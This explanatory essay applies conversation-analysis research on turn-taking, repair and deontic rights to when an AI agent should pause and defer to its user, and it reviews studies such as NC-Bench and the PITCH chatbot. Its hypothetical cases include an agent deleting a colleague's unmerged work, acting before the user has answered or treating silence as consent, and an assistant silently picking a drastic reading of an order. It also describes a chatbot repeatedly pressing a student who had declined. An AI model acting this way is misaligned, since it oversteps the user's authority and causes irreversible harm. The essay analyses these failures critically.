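# Conversational turn-taking norms and when an AI agent should hand control back to the user

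## How people take turns, and how an AI agent's turn ends

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle who talks next, and when. It is a central subject of conversation analysis, which studies how people organise talk, using detailed transcripts of recorded, naturally occurring interaction. Analysts have worked out how a speaker passes the turn to someone else, what sort of reply each kind of turn calls for, and how people correct misunderstandings.

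A similar-looking problem comes up with AI agents, which are AI models that use tools (a file system, a web browser, an email account) to carry out a task over many steps. A user gives the agent a job in ordinary language, and the agent works for minutes or hours, then stops and waits. Deference means stopping to pass a decision back to the user instead of making it alone. An agent may delete the wrong folder if it defers too rarely, but if it defers too often, the user ends up doing the work by answering its questions, and the agent is hardly worth having.

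The founders of conversation analysis described how people talk with one another, not how AI agents should behave, so every step from their rules to an agent's conduct is an inference that needs defending. The argument about agents still relies heavily on their terms, which are more exact than everyday ones.

### The rules of 1974

In 1974 Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, proposed a model of how the turn passes from one speaker to the next. Working from tape recordings of ordinary talk, they wanted to explain why people nearly always speak one at a time, and why most changes of speaker happen with little or no gap or overlap, even though nobody fixes the order of speakers or the length of turns beforehand.

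In their account, a speaker builds a turn out of units, each of which can be a single word, a phrase, a clause or a sentence. While a unit is under way, a listener can tell roughly what it will take to finish it. The point where it could be finished is a transition-relevance place, where the turn could be complete and another speaker may properly take over. A change of speaker is possible there, as Iwasaki (2024) stresses in *Transition-relevance place (TRP)*, but it need not happen.

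In one of the recordings, Penny says "I jus' thought it was so kind of stupid" and runs straight on into "I didn' even say anything when I came ho:me" (the colon marks a stretched sound). Janet starts to speak right after "stupid" but stops after one sound. She tries again after "anything", where the sentence could also have ended, and stops again. She gets the turn only after "home", where the grammar and the intonation are both complete. Her false starts are good evidence for the model because they fall where a unit could be complete, even though Penny left no silence for her to go by.

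At the first transition-relevance place of any turn, three rules apply in order:

1. If the current speaker has selected someone to speak next, that person has the right and the duty to speak, and nobody else has either.
2. If the current speaker has selected nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on, but need not.

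If the current speaker continues, all three rules apply again at each later transition-relevance place until someone else takes over.

The transcripts have examples of each. Sara, offering something around, asks "Bill you want some?" and Bill says "No". She selects Bill as the next speaker by naming him and asking a question. Jim asks a group "Any a' you guys read that story about Walter Mitty?" without picking out anyone in particular, and Ken gets the turn by being the first to start, saying "I did". Roger, who is being sarcastic about some policemen, finishes a sentence, and when nobody speaks for 0.9 seconds, he adds "They're wonderful".

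Because the turn-taking rules apply in order, a speaker who wants to choose the next speaker has to do it before the first transition-relevance place, after which anyone can start. Someone who wants to start has to do it right at that place, before the current speaker continues and perhaps selects somebody else. This puts pressure on everyone to keep turns short when there are three or more people, but not when there are two. Sacks and colleagues point out that a listener in a two-person conversation can let a transition-relevance place pass and still be quite sure of getting a turn later, as long as the speaker has not asked for a reply. The turns always alternate, but their length varies.

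With only a user and a single agent, there is never much doubt about who goes next, if the turn-taking model carries over at all. The remaining question is how much the agent may do before its turn ends.

The rules also help identify whose silence it is when nobody is speaking. Silence in the middle of a unit is a pause, and other people at first don't speak during it. Silence after a possible ending is a gap, which people try to keep short. If nobody takes the chance to speak, a gap can grow into a lapse. One pair in the recordings go quiet once for 14 seconds and once for 90. After a speaker has selected someone to speak next, though, any silence belongs to the person selected. Schegloff and Sacks's *Opening up Closings* quotes a story from a recorded conversation in which a visitor rings his hosts, who are already paying for his room, and asks them to book one for his parents. There is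 "a deep silence" at the other end, and the visitor hurries to add that his parents will pay for their own. He took the silence to be the hosts', guessed the reason for it, and filled it as if it had been a pause in his own turn.

Under these rules, a conversation should not end just after a speaker has selected someone to go next, and it rarely does. People also can't close a conversation just by falling silent, because the other person will interpret the silence as part of the conversation, for example as anger or brusqueness. They need something like an exchange of goodbyes to agree that the rules no longer apply.

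Sacks and colleagues said their model was certainly wrong or insufficient in several respects. They had a little evidence that it fit other languages, from Thai and a New Guinea creole, but said more was needed. They also meant the model only for conversation, which they placed at one end of a range of turn-taking systems, with ceremony at the other end and meetings and debates in between. According to Fitzgerald (2025), in *'A simplest systematics for the organization of turn-taking for conversation'*, the three were sociologists who found it hard to publish in their own discipline at the time. Their paper remains the most cited article in the linguistics journal that published it.

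### What a turn makes due

The turn-taking rules don't specify what people do with their turns. Conversation analysts describe this using the adjacency pair, two linked turns by different speakers in which the first calls for the second. Examples include a question and its answer, an exchange of greetings, and an offer and its reply. In *Adjacency pair*, an entry in the field's online encyclopedia emcawiki, Don asks "Dju want a knife?" and Bet answers "Oh yea:h" before he finishes the sentence.

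Under Schegloff and Sacks's basic rule, a speaker who has produced something recognisable as the first part of a pair should stop at the first possible ending, and another speaker should start there with a second part of the matching type. Analysts call the tie between the two parts conditional relevance. *Conditional relevance* (Turowetz, 2023) describes it as a first action making a fitting response relevant. If no response comes, people notice its absence, which is why the hosts' silence on the telephone meant something.

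Asking someone a question obliges them to answer, but their answer doesn't oblige the asker to say anything more. For example, Sharon asks Mark, "You didn' come tuh talk tuh Karen?" and Mark explains that he and Karen are having a fight. The next people to make a sound are Ruthie, who laughs, and Karen, not Sharon.

An insert sequence is a short exchange between the two halves of a pair, such as a clarifying question before an answer. Marrese (2023), in *Insert expansion (sequence)*, uses the stock example, in which Betty asks Marcia, "Was last night the first time you met Missiz Kelly?" After a second's silence Marcia says "Met whom?", Betty repeats the name, and Marcia answers the original question with "Yes." The person who owes the reply starts the insert sequence in order to be able to reply. Sometimes, as here, it clears up trouble with the question. In other cases the question is clear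 but the person needs something else first, as when a friend who is asked "Can you book us a table?" wants to know how many are coming before saying yes or no. Either way it delays the reply, and Marrese notes that it can raise the prospect of an unwelcome answer. Someone who asks "What day is it again?" before replying to an invitation may be preparing to decline.

Preference, the term most likely to mislead, is a structural bias in talk towards one kind of response, usually agreement or compliance. In the recording with the shoes and the sweater, J offers, "Oh I could drive if you want me to." C replies, "Well no I'll drive". An offer favours acceptance, so accepting is the preferred response and C's refusal is a dispreferred one. The "Well" at the start is typical of dispreferred responses. Preferred responses tend to be prompt and plain, while *Preference* (Pillet-Shore, 2023) lists delays,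 stumbles, apologies, qualifications and reasons as common features of dispreferred ones.

Which response is preferred doesn't depend on what J or C wanted. J may have been dreading the drive and delighted to hear "no", but acceptance would still have been the preferred response to the offer. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks say in a footnote to *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977) that they use "preference" to describe how turns and sequences are organised, not the participants' motivations. Most of the field agrees, though Pillet-Shore reports a minority view that preference does concern personal wishes, or at least the conventional ways of expressing them. The term is even more confusing in AI, where it does refer to people's own preferences. Developers train chat models on "preference data", which records which of two answers a human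 rater liked better.

People can also deliver a reply in a manner that usually goes with the opposite one. A late acceptance sounds reluctant, and an immediate refusal with no reason sounds rude. Timing is also a less reliable sign than the early work suggested. Kendrick and Torreira (2015), in *The timing and construction of preference*, measured 195 responses in recorded telephone calls and found no systematic difference in timing between the most frequent cases of preferred and dispreferred responses. Dispreferred responses clearly outnumbered preferred ones only after gaps of 700 milliseconds or more. The difference was clearer when they took account of whether the speaker qualified the reply. A listener can therefore learn rather little from a short delay alone, and the wording is the better clue.

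### Repair and grounding

Repair is the set of practices speakers use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. It covers more than correcting errors. Someone searching for a name ("a girl na:med uh") is doing repair even though nothing said so far is wrong, and speakers leave many errors uncorrected.

Schegloff and colleagues distinguish who starts a repair from who completes it. The person whose talk contained the trouble or someone else can take either step, and all four combinations occur in their recordings.

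| Who starts it | Who completes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | The speaker | Someone talks of people who were "go:ne this yea:r I mean this quarter". |
| A listener | The speaker | Dan has just said that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?" and Dan changes it to "Well he was." |
| The speaker | A listener | A speaker cannot think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts." |
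| A listener | A listener | A speaker says that a group was "playing arou:nd", and the listener puts in "fooling around". |

An attempt can also fail. Roger asks Ken for an opinion, Ken says "Hm?" after two seconds, and Roger gives up: "Fergetit."

The second row matters most for agents. When an agent asks about an unclear instruction, it starts the repair as the listener and leaves the user, as the speaker, to complete it. The question can be open, like "Hm?", or it can be a candidate understanding, which offers a guess for the other person to confirm or correct. In a British recording, someone mentions "that young gentleman from" the park, the other person says "Joe Wright you mean?", and the first speaker says yes.

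That last exchange comes from *Grounding in Communication* (1991), by the psychologists Clark and Brennan, who built on the work on turns and repair. Grounding means establishing that both parties understand each other well enough to go on. In their main example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "Yeah", and Barbara says "No". Clark and Brennan say that Alan's first words only presented the question, and that he had not asked it, or completed his contribution, until Barbara's starting to answer gave evidence that she had understood.

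People never understand each other perfectly, so they need a standard for when to move on. Clark and Brennan put it at understanding "sufficient for current purposes", which means the standard depends on the purpose. A nod is enough for gossip, but in calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back word for word more than 70 per cent of the time, since a telephone number that is nearly right is useless. By extension, an instruction to delete something seems to call for firmer evidence of understanding than an instruction to summarise it, though Clark and Brennan do not make this claim.

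### What happens in an agent's turn

An agent turn is everything an agent does between a user's message and the point where it stops and waits. Suppose a small firm's bookkeeper types, "Clear the old invoices out of the shared folder." This request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something the agent needs to carry it out as the user intends. The bookkeeper hasn't said how old an invoice must be to count as old, or whether "clear out" means to delete the invoices or move them somewhere else.

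A program sits between the model and the tools. It passes the model the bookkeeper's message, along with standing instructions from the developer and a list of the available tools. The model then produces text, which may include reasoning about the task and may include a tool call, which is an instruction in a fixed format to do one definite thing, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the text the model is working from, and runs the model again on this longer text. In the usual design, this loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call.

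So there is typically no separate part of the system that watches for the right moment to stop. On each pass the model either produces another call or produces a message to the user, and its training has made one or the other more likely. (Developers also cap the time or money an agent can spend, which ends some turns rather abruptly.)

Apart from such caps, an agent's turn can end because the work is finished. The agent reports that it has moved 212 invoices, then waits. In the 1974 model's terms, this completes a long adjacency pair that the request opened, and the bookkeeper, like Sharon, doesn't have to respond. The report is still needed, much as goodbyes are on the telephone, because a blank screen could mean that the agent has finished, is still working or has crashed.

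The agent may instead ask a question, such as "Do you mean everything before 2024?" This is the first part of a new pair, so the bookkeeper's answer is now due, while the original request remains open. The question and its answer form an insert sequence, as in the "Met whom?" example, with the agent in Marcia's position.

A request for approval looks much like any other question on the screen, but the agent can have stopped for a different reason. It has chosen an action, such as deleting 212 files, and the user only has to say yes or no. Often it stops because the developer or the user has set a rule that certain commands need permission, and the program holds the call until someone gives it. The user has to reply whether the rule or the model caused the stop, but only a stop the model chose is evidence of the agent's judgement about when to ask.

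The user can also end the agent's turn by interrupting, as when the bookkeeper sees it working on the wrong files and presses stop. A stop button works at any point, including halfway through a batch of deletions, whereas a listener in conversation usually bids for the turn at or near a transition-relevance place, as Janet did both times.

How far the comparison with speech holds is disputed, and three differences bear on it. The first is that written turns don't overlap. The agent's message arrives whole, and so does the user's, so there is no counterpart to the false starts and well-timed "uh huh" at the edges of spoken turns. Clark and Brennan analysed this difference for the media of their day. A face-to-face listener receives words as the speaker produces them and can respond at the same time. A reader of email can do neither, but can reread the message later, and the writer can revise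 it before sending. Changing speakers takes almost no effort face to face but a good deal by email, where it is a little like starting the exchange afresh, so people do more in each turn. Exchanges with a long-running agent are closer to email than to talk, so they probably encourage long turns too, though there may be other reasons agents take them.

The user may also be absent, since much of the point of having an agent is being able to hand over a task and go to lunch. In speech, a listener's silence at a transition-relevance place is meaningful because the listener was there and could have spoken. Clark and Brennan count continued attention as the most basic evidence that someone is following, but a user's silence during an agent's turn is not evidence of attention. The third of the 1974 rules allows a speaker to go on if nobody else starts, but it assumes that somebody could have started.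 If the agent asks a question while the user is at lunch, the work may stop for an hour over something the agent could have guessed.

Absence also removes some of the foresight that the turn-taking model depends on. Listeners can predict when a sentence will end, but a user who has just sent a request often can't tell whether the agent will stop after two tool calls or two hundred, unless it has posted a plan. Sacks and colleagues remarked in passing that speakers might not be able to use units in the same way if listeners could not foresee where they end, and an agent's turn seems to be such a unit.

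The most consequential difference is that an agent's actions change things between messages. When Penny runs on past the place where Janet might have come in, the result is more talk. If Dan is wrong about Al, three words put it right. Repair in conversation can wait for the next turn because the trouble is mostly still only words. But an agent that keeps working when the bookkeeper might have stepped in may have emptied a folder or sent forty emails to clients, and it may not be possible to undo that in a later turn.

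The agent could hand control back to the bookkeeper at several points. It could ask what "old" means before touching anything. It could look through the folder first, find that a dozen of the older invoices are still unpaid, and raise that. It could handle the easy cases and stop just before the first deletion, or move everything into an archive that the bookkeeper can restore and report at the end. A human assistant might reasonably do any of these. At which point should the agent stop?

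## The view that an agent should stop where the user's reply is due

One view bases an agent's stopping points on the structure of conversation. On this view, an agent should stop once it has written something that calls for a reply from the user, and keep working while it still owes the user a reply. No conversation analyst seems to have developed this into a rule for agents, though a few researchers have tested chatbots against parts of the same structure.

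The rule's main attraction is that anyone can check whether an agent followed it. A log of what the agent wrote and did is enough to tell whether a reply was due and whether the agent waited for it. The checker doesn't have to estimate how confident the model was or how much harm a mistake would have done. Users also don't have to learn the rule, since they already follow it with one another.

Suppose a developer, Ruth, types "Clear the old branches out of the repo." A repo, or repository, is the shared store of a program's source code and its history. A branch is a separate line of changes that someone can work on without disturbing the main version, and merging adds those changes to the main version. Deleting a branch is just tidying up if it has been merged, but otherwise may destroy the only copy of someone's work. Ruth's repo has 27 branches that nobody has touched for six months. Of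 these, 26 have been merged, and the other holds two weeks of unmerged work by her colleague Owen.

### When the request arrives

Ruth's request is the first half of an adjacency pair, so the agent should now comply or refuse. It shouldn't stop to ask "Would you like me to go ahead?", because that hands back the turn she has just given it, and her answer would only repeat that she wants the job done.

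The agent may stop here to ask what she means by "old". The question would be a proper insert sequence, like "Met whom?", because the agent could use the answer to comply. But it doesn't have to ask. Sacks and colleagues point out that speakers are never obliged to select the next speaker. The agent could look at the branches first and find that people have worked on all the others in the past two weeks, which leaves little doubt about which ones are old.

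An agent can also stop too early without asking anything. Suppose it writes "I'll go through the branches and remove the stale ones" and ends its turn without making a tool call. Ruth has no question to answer, the job isn't done, and each party can reasonably think the other is busy. The reply was still due from the agent, so stopping there breaks the rule as much as failing to wait does.

### Between tool calls

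Next the agent lists the branches, looks up when each last changed and checks which are merged. The obvious way to extend the 1974 model is to treat the gaps between these calls as transition-relevance places, where Ruth could take a turn.

The comparison gives the agent a rather weak right to continue. In conversation, a speaker who gets the turn has an exclusive right to it only until the first point where it could be complete. After that, Sacks and colleagues say, the speaker may continue one unit at a time if nobody else starts. Similarly, an agent that makes 200 calls in a row relies on 200 short permissions, each of which depends on Ruth having had a chance to speak.

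Whether the user has a chance to speak during a run depends on the interface. If the program locks the text box until the agent has finished, the run has no transition-relevance places. If the program lets her type but holds her message until the end, her turn comes too late to change anything. The gap between model calls works like the end of a spoken sentence only if the program adds her message to the model's input before the next call. She also needs to see roughly what the agent is doing, or she won't know that there is anything to say.

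With such an interface, the agent need not stop at the gaps. The 1974 rules set no maximum length for a turn, and Ruth, as the only other party, is sure to get one later. But that assurance helps her less than it would help a listener in conversation, because a turn that comes after the agent has deleted Owen's branch may be too late.

Sacks and colleagues observe that people prefer to raise problems of hearing or understanding directly after the turn that caused them. In speech, that is usually soon enough. With an agent, Ruth's last chance to prevent a mistake is the gap before an irreversible call, so a defender of the view would want the agent to say what it is about to do and leave her time to object. Under the turn-taking rules, though, that gap is no different from any other, because listing branches and deleting them are both just units after which someone else could speak.

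### Whose decision is the next step?

The turn-taking rules therefore give no guidance when the agent reaches Owen's branch. Nobody has asked Ruth anything and her request is still open, so the rules allow the agent to make its next call, whatever that is. If deleting this branch differs from deleting the other 26, it must be because someone else is entitled to decide what happens to it.

Conversation analysts call people's rights to determine their own and others' actions deontic rights. In *Deontic Rights in Interaction*, Stevanovic (2013) studied these rights in fifteen video-recorded meetings where Finnish pastors and cantors (church musicians) planned services and other events. These meetings were suitable because it was unclear who outranked whom. Stevanovic had worked as a cantor and was the cantor in a first trial recording. Watching it, Stevanovic was shocked at having ignored the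 pastor's proposals so consistently.

In a 2012 article from the same work, Stevanovic and Anssi Peräkylä compared two ways of bringing up a future event. A proposal implies that there is a decision to make and that it depends on the other person, whose approval then becomes relevant. An announcement presents the event as a fact. The listener may answer an announcement with *selvä* ("alright"), which accepts the speaker's right to decide, or with *aha* ("I see"), which treats it only as news. A listener who instead says that the plan is a good one is implicitly claiming a say in it.

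An agent faces the same choice of wording. By writing "I'm deleting Owen's branch", it claims the right to decide, whereas by writing "I could delete Owen's branch too", it offers Ruth that right and makes her answer due. The natural rule is to announce the steps that are the agent's to decide and propose the rest. Announcing a doubtful step and taking the user's "OK" as permission is risky, because an English "OK" can be used like either Finnish word. Stevanovic cautions that displays of compliance in the two languages may not correspond exactly.

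The meaning of a message depends on who sends it as well as how it is worded. Stevanovic distinguishes the rights people claim by how they speak (deontic stance) from the rights they have because of who they are (deontic status). A very senior person can phrase an order as a tentative question and count on everyone to hear it as an order. So an agent misunderstands the head of Ruth's department if it treats "Could we maybe clear out some branches?" as an invitation to discuss the idea.

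Status also has limits. *Deontic authority* (Stevanovic, 2023) follows an older analysis in which authority always involves someone who has it, someone subject to it, and a field in which it holds. It exists only as far as other people accept it. Ruth has authority over the agent for tidying the repository. It is less clear that her authority covers Owen's unfinished work, and she can't give the agent a right she doesn't have. If the decision is Owen's, even a "yes" from Ruth may not settle it, and the agent has no conversation open with Owen.

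Heritage (2012), in *Epistemics in action*, argues that a speaker's epistemic status, meaning how much they know about the matter relative to the listener, takes precedence over grammar in determining whether a turn gives information or asks for it. An example in emcawiki's *Epistemic Status* is "You know where he is then", which has the form of a statement, but people hear it as a question because the speaker knows less than the listener.

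An agent that writes "Owen's branch is probably abandoned" to Ruth, who sits next to Owen, has in effect asked her whether it is. On this view the agent should then wait for her reply, which a program that looked only for question marks would not do. Some researchers dispute how much weight Heritage gives to relative knowledge. *Discourse Studies* published a special issue on the subject in 2016, and Heritage wrote a rebuttal, *The ubiquity of epistemics* (2018). The inference about agents needs only the weaker claim that relative knowledge sometimes matters more than grammar in determining whether a sentence works as a question.

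The two kinds of right suggest that an agent should ask itself, before each step, whose decision it is. Neither Stevanovic nor Heritage proposes this test, since both were writing about people, but it sorts Ruth's case fairly well. The agent can look up whether a branch is merged, so it should do that instead of asking. Ruth knows what she means by "old", and the agent can only guess. But even if the agent read every line of Owen's work and correctly concluded that the code was useless, it would still have no right to delete it. It should ask about the branch, or leave it alone and tell her so.

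### After the agent has asked

Suppose the agent asks Ruth, "Owen's branch has two weeks of unmerged work on it. Delete that too?" The view is strongest here. The question selects Ruth as the next speaker, which gives her alone the right to the next turn. If the agent deletes the branch without waiting for her reply, it breaks the rule it invoked by asking.

This can happen by accident, because many models can produce a sentence and a tool call in the same output, and the usual loop doesn't stop for a message that contains a call. The program then shows Ruth the question and deletes the branch before she has finished reading. Developers can prevent this by having the model ask its questions in separate messages, without tool calls, or by giving it a tool for asking questions that returns only after the user answers.

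It is less clear whether the agent may go on deleting the 26 merged branches while it waits. The rule is about who talks, so giving Ruth the next turn doesn't necessarily mean the agent must stop all work. A cook who asks a guest "Do you eat onions?" can keep peeling carrots until the answer comes, as long as the onions stay out of the pot. An agent can probably keep working too, as long as it doesn't act on the matter it asked about or on anything that depends on it.

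Ruth may be at lunch. The agent has selected her to speak next, so it can't carry on as a speaker does when nobody else starts. Sacks and colleagues say that a silence after someone has been selected can't properly become a lapse. An agent that waits ten minutes and then deletes the branch because "there was no objection" is acting as if it had never asked her. If it doesn't want to be held up, it can instead send a message that doesn't call for a reply, such as "I'm leaving Owen's branch alone unless you tell me otherwise," and go on working.

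Once Ruth answers "keep it", the insert sequence is over and the agent's compliance with her original request is due again. The agent should finish the job. Stopping to confirm that it understood "keep it" would mean asking a second question after she had plainly answered the first.

The report is the last stopping point. "I deleted 26 branches and kept Owen's" completes the pair, and the agent can stop there. Many assistants would add a question like "Would you like me to tidy up the documentation as well?" This selects Ruth to speak again when the exchange could have ended, and a conversation should not end just after a turn that selects the next speaker. She now has to answer a question about a job she never mentioned or leave it unanswered.

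### Attempts to build on the structure

*Conversation analysis for artificial intelligence* (Waring and Lee, 2026) reviews what conversation analysts have found in exchanges between people and AI systems, and the methodological difficulties of studying them. Two projects bear directly on when a system should hold back.

IBM's Natural Conversation Framework gives chatbot designers more than 120 patterns based on the structure of talk. Each is a short series of actions, such as an inquiry, an answer, a request to repeat the answer, and the repetition. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 interaction patterns to test whether language models produce the right kind of action at the right moment. The basic set has 180 short transcripts in which a user asks something, has trouble with the answer or closes the matter. Another 180 cover much the same patterns but supply a passage of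 text that the model must answer from. The remaining 360 involve complex requests, where the model often has to collect details before it can help.

Each transcript ends just before the assistant's turn, and the model under test writes that turn. A second model labels the turn as an answer, an acknowledgement, a request for details or another kind of action, and the response passes if the label is on the list of acceptable ones. Moore and colleagues found that this judge agreed with one human annotator on pass or fail for 95 per cent of 60 responses. They tested six small open models and one commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The scores are percentages of responses that passed.

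| Model | Basic | With a passage | Complex requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Granite 8B | 86 | 78 | 76 |
| Llama 3B | 75 | 70 | 67 |
| Llama 8B | 78 | 80 | 71 |
| Qwen 3B | 91 | 86 | 62 |
| Qwen 7B | 91 | 85 | 75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 | 86 | 76 |

Model size made little consistent difference. The smaller Qwen model tied for first place on the basic set and came last on complex requests. When models failed, they usually produced more than the situation called for, even though the sample prompts asked for replies of about one sentence. When a user closed the topic with something like "Got it", the models responded acceptably about 75 per cent of the time, and most of the failures were further explanation. After "Never mind", they passed about 84 per cent of the time, and the most common failure was continuing to answer. When asked to repeat themselves, they passed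 only 21 per cent of the time, and most of the failures were rephrasings.

If a chat model keeps talking after the user says "Never mind", it wastes a few seconds of the user's time. An agent that keeps working might do more serious harm, such as deleting files. NC-Bench doesn't show that agents behave this way, though, because in its transcripts the user says "Never mind" after the assistant has replied, when no task is under way.

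The results on asking look better. When a user left out details, the models asked for them in 78 to 93 per cent of cases. But the instructions listed the details to ask for. In one sample prompt, the model plays a used-car salesman who must find out the type of car, the fuel and the price range, and ask about any of these the shopper leaves out. This tests whether a model can follow an instruction to ask. Ruth's request came with no such list, and much of the difficulty for her agent is in noticing that a detail is missing.

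When users corrected an earlier detail, some models also tended to keep asking for information they already had instead of fulfilling the corrected request, the same mistake as asking Ruth to confirm "keep it". The smaller Qwen model handled only 35 per cent of these corrections acceptably.

Moore and colleagues present their benchmark as a controlled diagnostic of the next turn only, and acknowledge that it can't capture anything that develops over several turns. No model in it used tools, so it doesn't test the behaviors that matter most for the view about agents, namely whether a model waits after asking, stops before a step that isn't its own to decide, and resumes the job after the answer. Results from small models are also weak evidence about the largest current ones.

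Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) observed turn-taking over a longer period in *Having Lunch Now*. Their chatbot, PITCH, was a productivity coach that ran on GPT-4. For two weeks in 2024, it messaged twelve graduate students every morning to ask about their plans and every evening to ask how the day had gone, which produced 336 conversations.

The students kept many habits from human conversation, as one would expect if the view is right. They greeted PITCH, thanked it, and often gave reasons when they turned down its advice. Five sent it progress reports it hadn't asked for.

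PITCH was worse at conversing with people. It often asked several questions in one message, and it replied to every incoming message immediately. One evening it asked a student how the day had gone and whether they had managed to tackle all the planned tasks. The student wrote "Perfect". PITCH treated that as the whole answer and asked which task had been the most engaging. The student's next message was "Yes, I started all of them", so PITCH asked about focus and energy, and the student wrote "Hopefully I will finish by this weekend". Together, the three messages are a sensible answer to the first question, but the second and third make little sense as replies to the questions just before them.

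Abbas and colleagues found belated answers of this kind in 3.0 per cent of turns. They attribute these answers to PITCH, which kept opening new adjacency pairs while the student was still completing the old one. They recommend that such a system leave time for the reply, treat messages that come close together as possible parts of one answer, and sometimes stay silent.

The mistake could be more serious for an agent. Suppose Ruth's agent asks in one message whether six months is the right cut-off and whether to delete Owen's branch. She types "yes", presses enter, and starts typing "but keep Owen's". An agent that resumes as soon as any message arrives may delete the branch before she finishes typing. The agent therefore has to wait until the user's reply is complete, which is harder to detect in text than in speech, where intonation helps.

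PITCH also had trouble ending conversations. It sent the last message in every conversation, and answered one student's second "Bye" with another farewell and an offer of more help. In 109 of the 336 conversations, about a third, the student left the last message unanswered. Abbas and colleagues worry that people will learn to ignore such a system, since silence is their only way to make it stop. Users might also learn to ignore an agent that ends every report with an offer, and then fail to answer when it has an important question. The study shows how these problems arise, but it can't show how common they are, because it had only twelve participants, nearly all of them computer science students, and used a chatbot designed to reply at once.

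### Should the agent have asked at all?

The main weakness of the view is that the agent itself makes the user's reply due, by asking. The turn-taking structure determines what should follow a question, but not whether the agent should have asked it. Sacks and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes no provision for the content of any turn. An agent breaks no turn-taking rule if it asks Ruth about each of the 27 branches separately and waits for every answer, or if it deletes everything without asking.

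In a real conversation one morning, the agent PITCH tried to get a student to set aside time for deep work. The student said they had a migraine. PITCH said it was sorry and asked about scheduling the session for later. It asked twice more, in different words, before the student wrote "No thanks". PITCH had waited for an answer each time and got one, so the order of turns was fine, but it should still have dropped the subject.

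The test of whose decision it is partly fills the gap, but asking also imposes on the user. According to emcawiki's *Deontic rights*, someone who makes a proposal claims a say in a future action and also claims the right to make the other person decide on it. Stevanovic (2015) calls these distal and proximal claims: distal claims concern future actions, and proximal claims concern who may start, continue or close a joint activity here and now. When the agent asks Ruth about Owen's branch, it gives up a distal right but takes a proximal one, because it has decided that she will now stop what she is doing and consider the question.

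The pastors and cantors also had to settle what to decide about before they could decide anything together, which Stevanovic calls a "meta-decision". They sometimes did this by presenting a plan as a thought, with words like "I was thinking that". The other person could take it up, or let it pass without having to refuse. An agent can do much the same by deleting the 26 merged branches, leaving Owen's, and noting this in its report. Ruth can then pursue the matter or ignore it. For minor doubts this is probably better than asking a question, at least where leaving something undone does no harm.

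A reply also doesn't guarantee that the user has decided anything. Stevanovic found that for a decision to be joint, the person who receives a proposal has to show that they understand what it is about, agree with it, and commit to it. If they go along without showing understanding or agreement, the decision is unilateral. A user who clicks "approve" without knowing what is on Owen's branch has gone along in this way. The agent would have made the decision, even though the log would show a question, a pause and an answer that followed every rule of turn-taking.

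Ruth may also try to hand the decision back. *It's your choice to make* (Toerien, 2026) describes neurology consultations in Britain in which doctors and patients each gave up the right to decide and tried to pass it to the other. Clinicians did this for several reasons, including to pursue the option they had recommended. If Ruth answers "whatever you think", she has given the reply that was due and it is the agent's turn again, but the agent knows no more than before about whose decision it is.

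If "whatever you think" settles the matter because Ruth has delegated the choice, as a defender might say, then her original request may have settled it too. If she runs the repository, and everyone on the team knows that branches are deleted after six months, then "Clear the old branches" already covered Owen's, and the agent's question makes her decide the same thing twice. On a team without that custom, asking could save two weeks of work. The sequence of turns is the same in both cases, but the team's habits and how much there is to lose are different.

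Another problem is that nearly every step of the job involves some decision, such as whether to keep a backup, whether to tell Owen, or which branch to delete first. All of these decisions are in some sense Ruth's, since the agent is doing the job for her. The agent can't stop for each one, so it needs a way to rank them, perhaps by whether the answer would be worth the interruption. Neither the turn-taking rules nor the rights to decide and to know provide a way to do this.

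## What repair and preference say about how to ask and how to object

An agent with a doubt worth raising has to decide how to word it. It may need to ask what the user meant or say that the plan looks like a mistake. Conversation analysts have studied how people do both. Their work on repair covers asking, and their work on preference covers refusing and disagreeing.

Suppose Nadia, who looks after the customer database of a small online shop, tells an agent, "Delete the old test accounts." Programmers create test accounts for made-up customers to check that the site works. The agent doesn't know how Nadia tells a test account from a real one, or how old an account must be to count as old.

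### Who fixes the trouble

Schegloff and colleagues' main finding is that the person whose words caused the trouble usually fixes it. This is partly because they get the first chance. Speakers can correct a word mid-turn or just after the turn ends, and most repairs start and finish there. The listener gets a chance in the next turn, and the speaker gets another in the turn after that. Nearly all repairs begin within these three turns.

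Listeners also rarely interrupt to point out a problem. They often let a short silence pass first, which gives the speaker time to notice it. When they do speak up, they mostly point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even if they know the answer. In a recording of three children playing tag, Steven says "eleven" instead of "seven" while counting, and the other two prompt him to correct himself, though either could have just said "seven". He counts "six, eleven eight nine ten", and Susan asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" Steven says it wrong again, and Nancy asks, "Eleven?" He finally says "Seven, eight, nine, ten", and Susan says, "That's better."

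Listeners sometimes correct a speaker outright, but they usually tone the correction down into a guess or a joke. When Ellen hears pigeons and imitates them, Bill offers, "Quail, I think." Schegloff and colleagues suggest that this is because a listener who understands well enough to correct the speaker also understands well enough to reply, and should do so. On this view, only a listener who is unsure has a good reason to hold up the conversation. Parents correcting children seem to be an exception, and the authors suspect, on limited evidence, that the same is true of correcting anyone still learning.

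The natural inference is that an agent should point to the trouble in a request and let the user settle it. If Nadia types "Delete the test accounts from 2052", the agent can ask "You mean 2025?" but shouldn't quietly delete the 2025 accounts.

The argument about confident listeners seems to support the opposite conclusion. A colleague who was sure that 2052 was a slip would start on the 2025 accounts. In conversation this is fairly safe, because the reply shows how the listener understood the request. Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and Zebrach starts pointing some out. She can tell from this that he has misunderstood, and she explains that she means the roads, not the shelters, before he has done anything more than point.

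A deletion may be impossible to undo by the next turn, so the agent should act on a confident guess only if it tells Nadia how it interpreted her request and can restore the accounts.

Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines how an AI assistant's undisclosed interpretation of a request might be passed from one reader to the next. A head of state asks the assistant to write to a defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare an action or carry it out. The assistant picks the more drastic reading and doesn't mention the ambiguity in the letter. The ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister reads a summary with no hedging and concludes that the matter is urgent.

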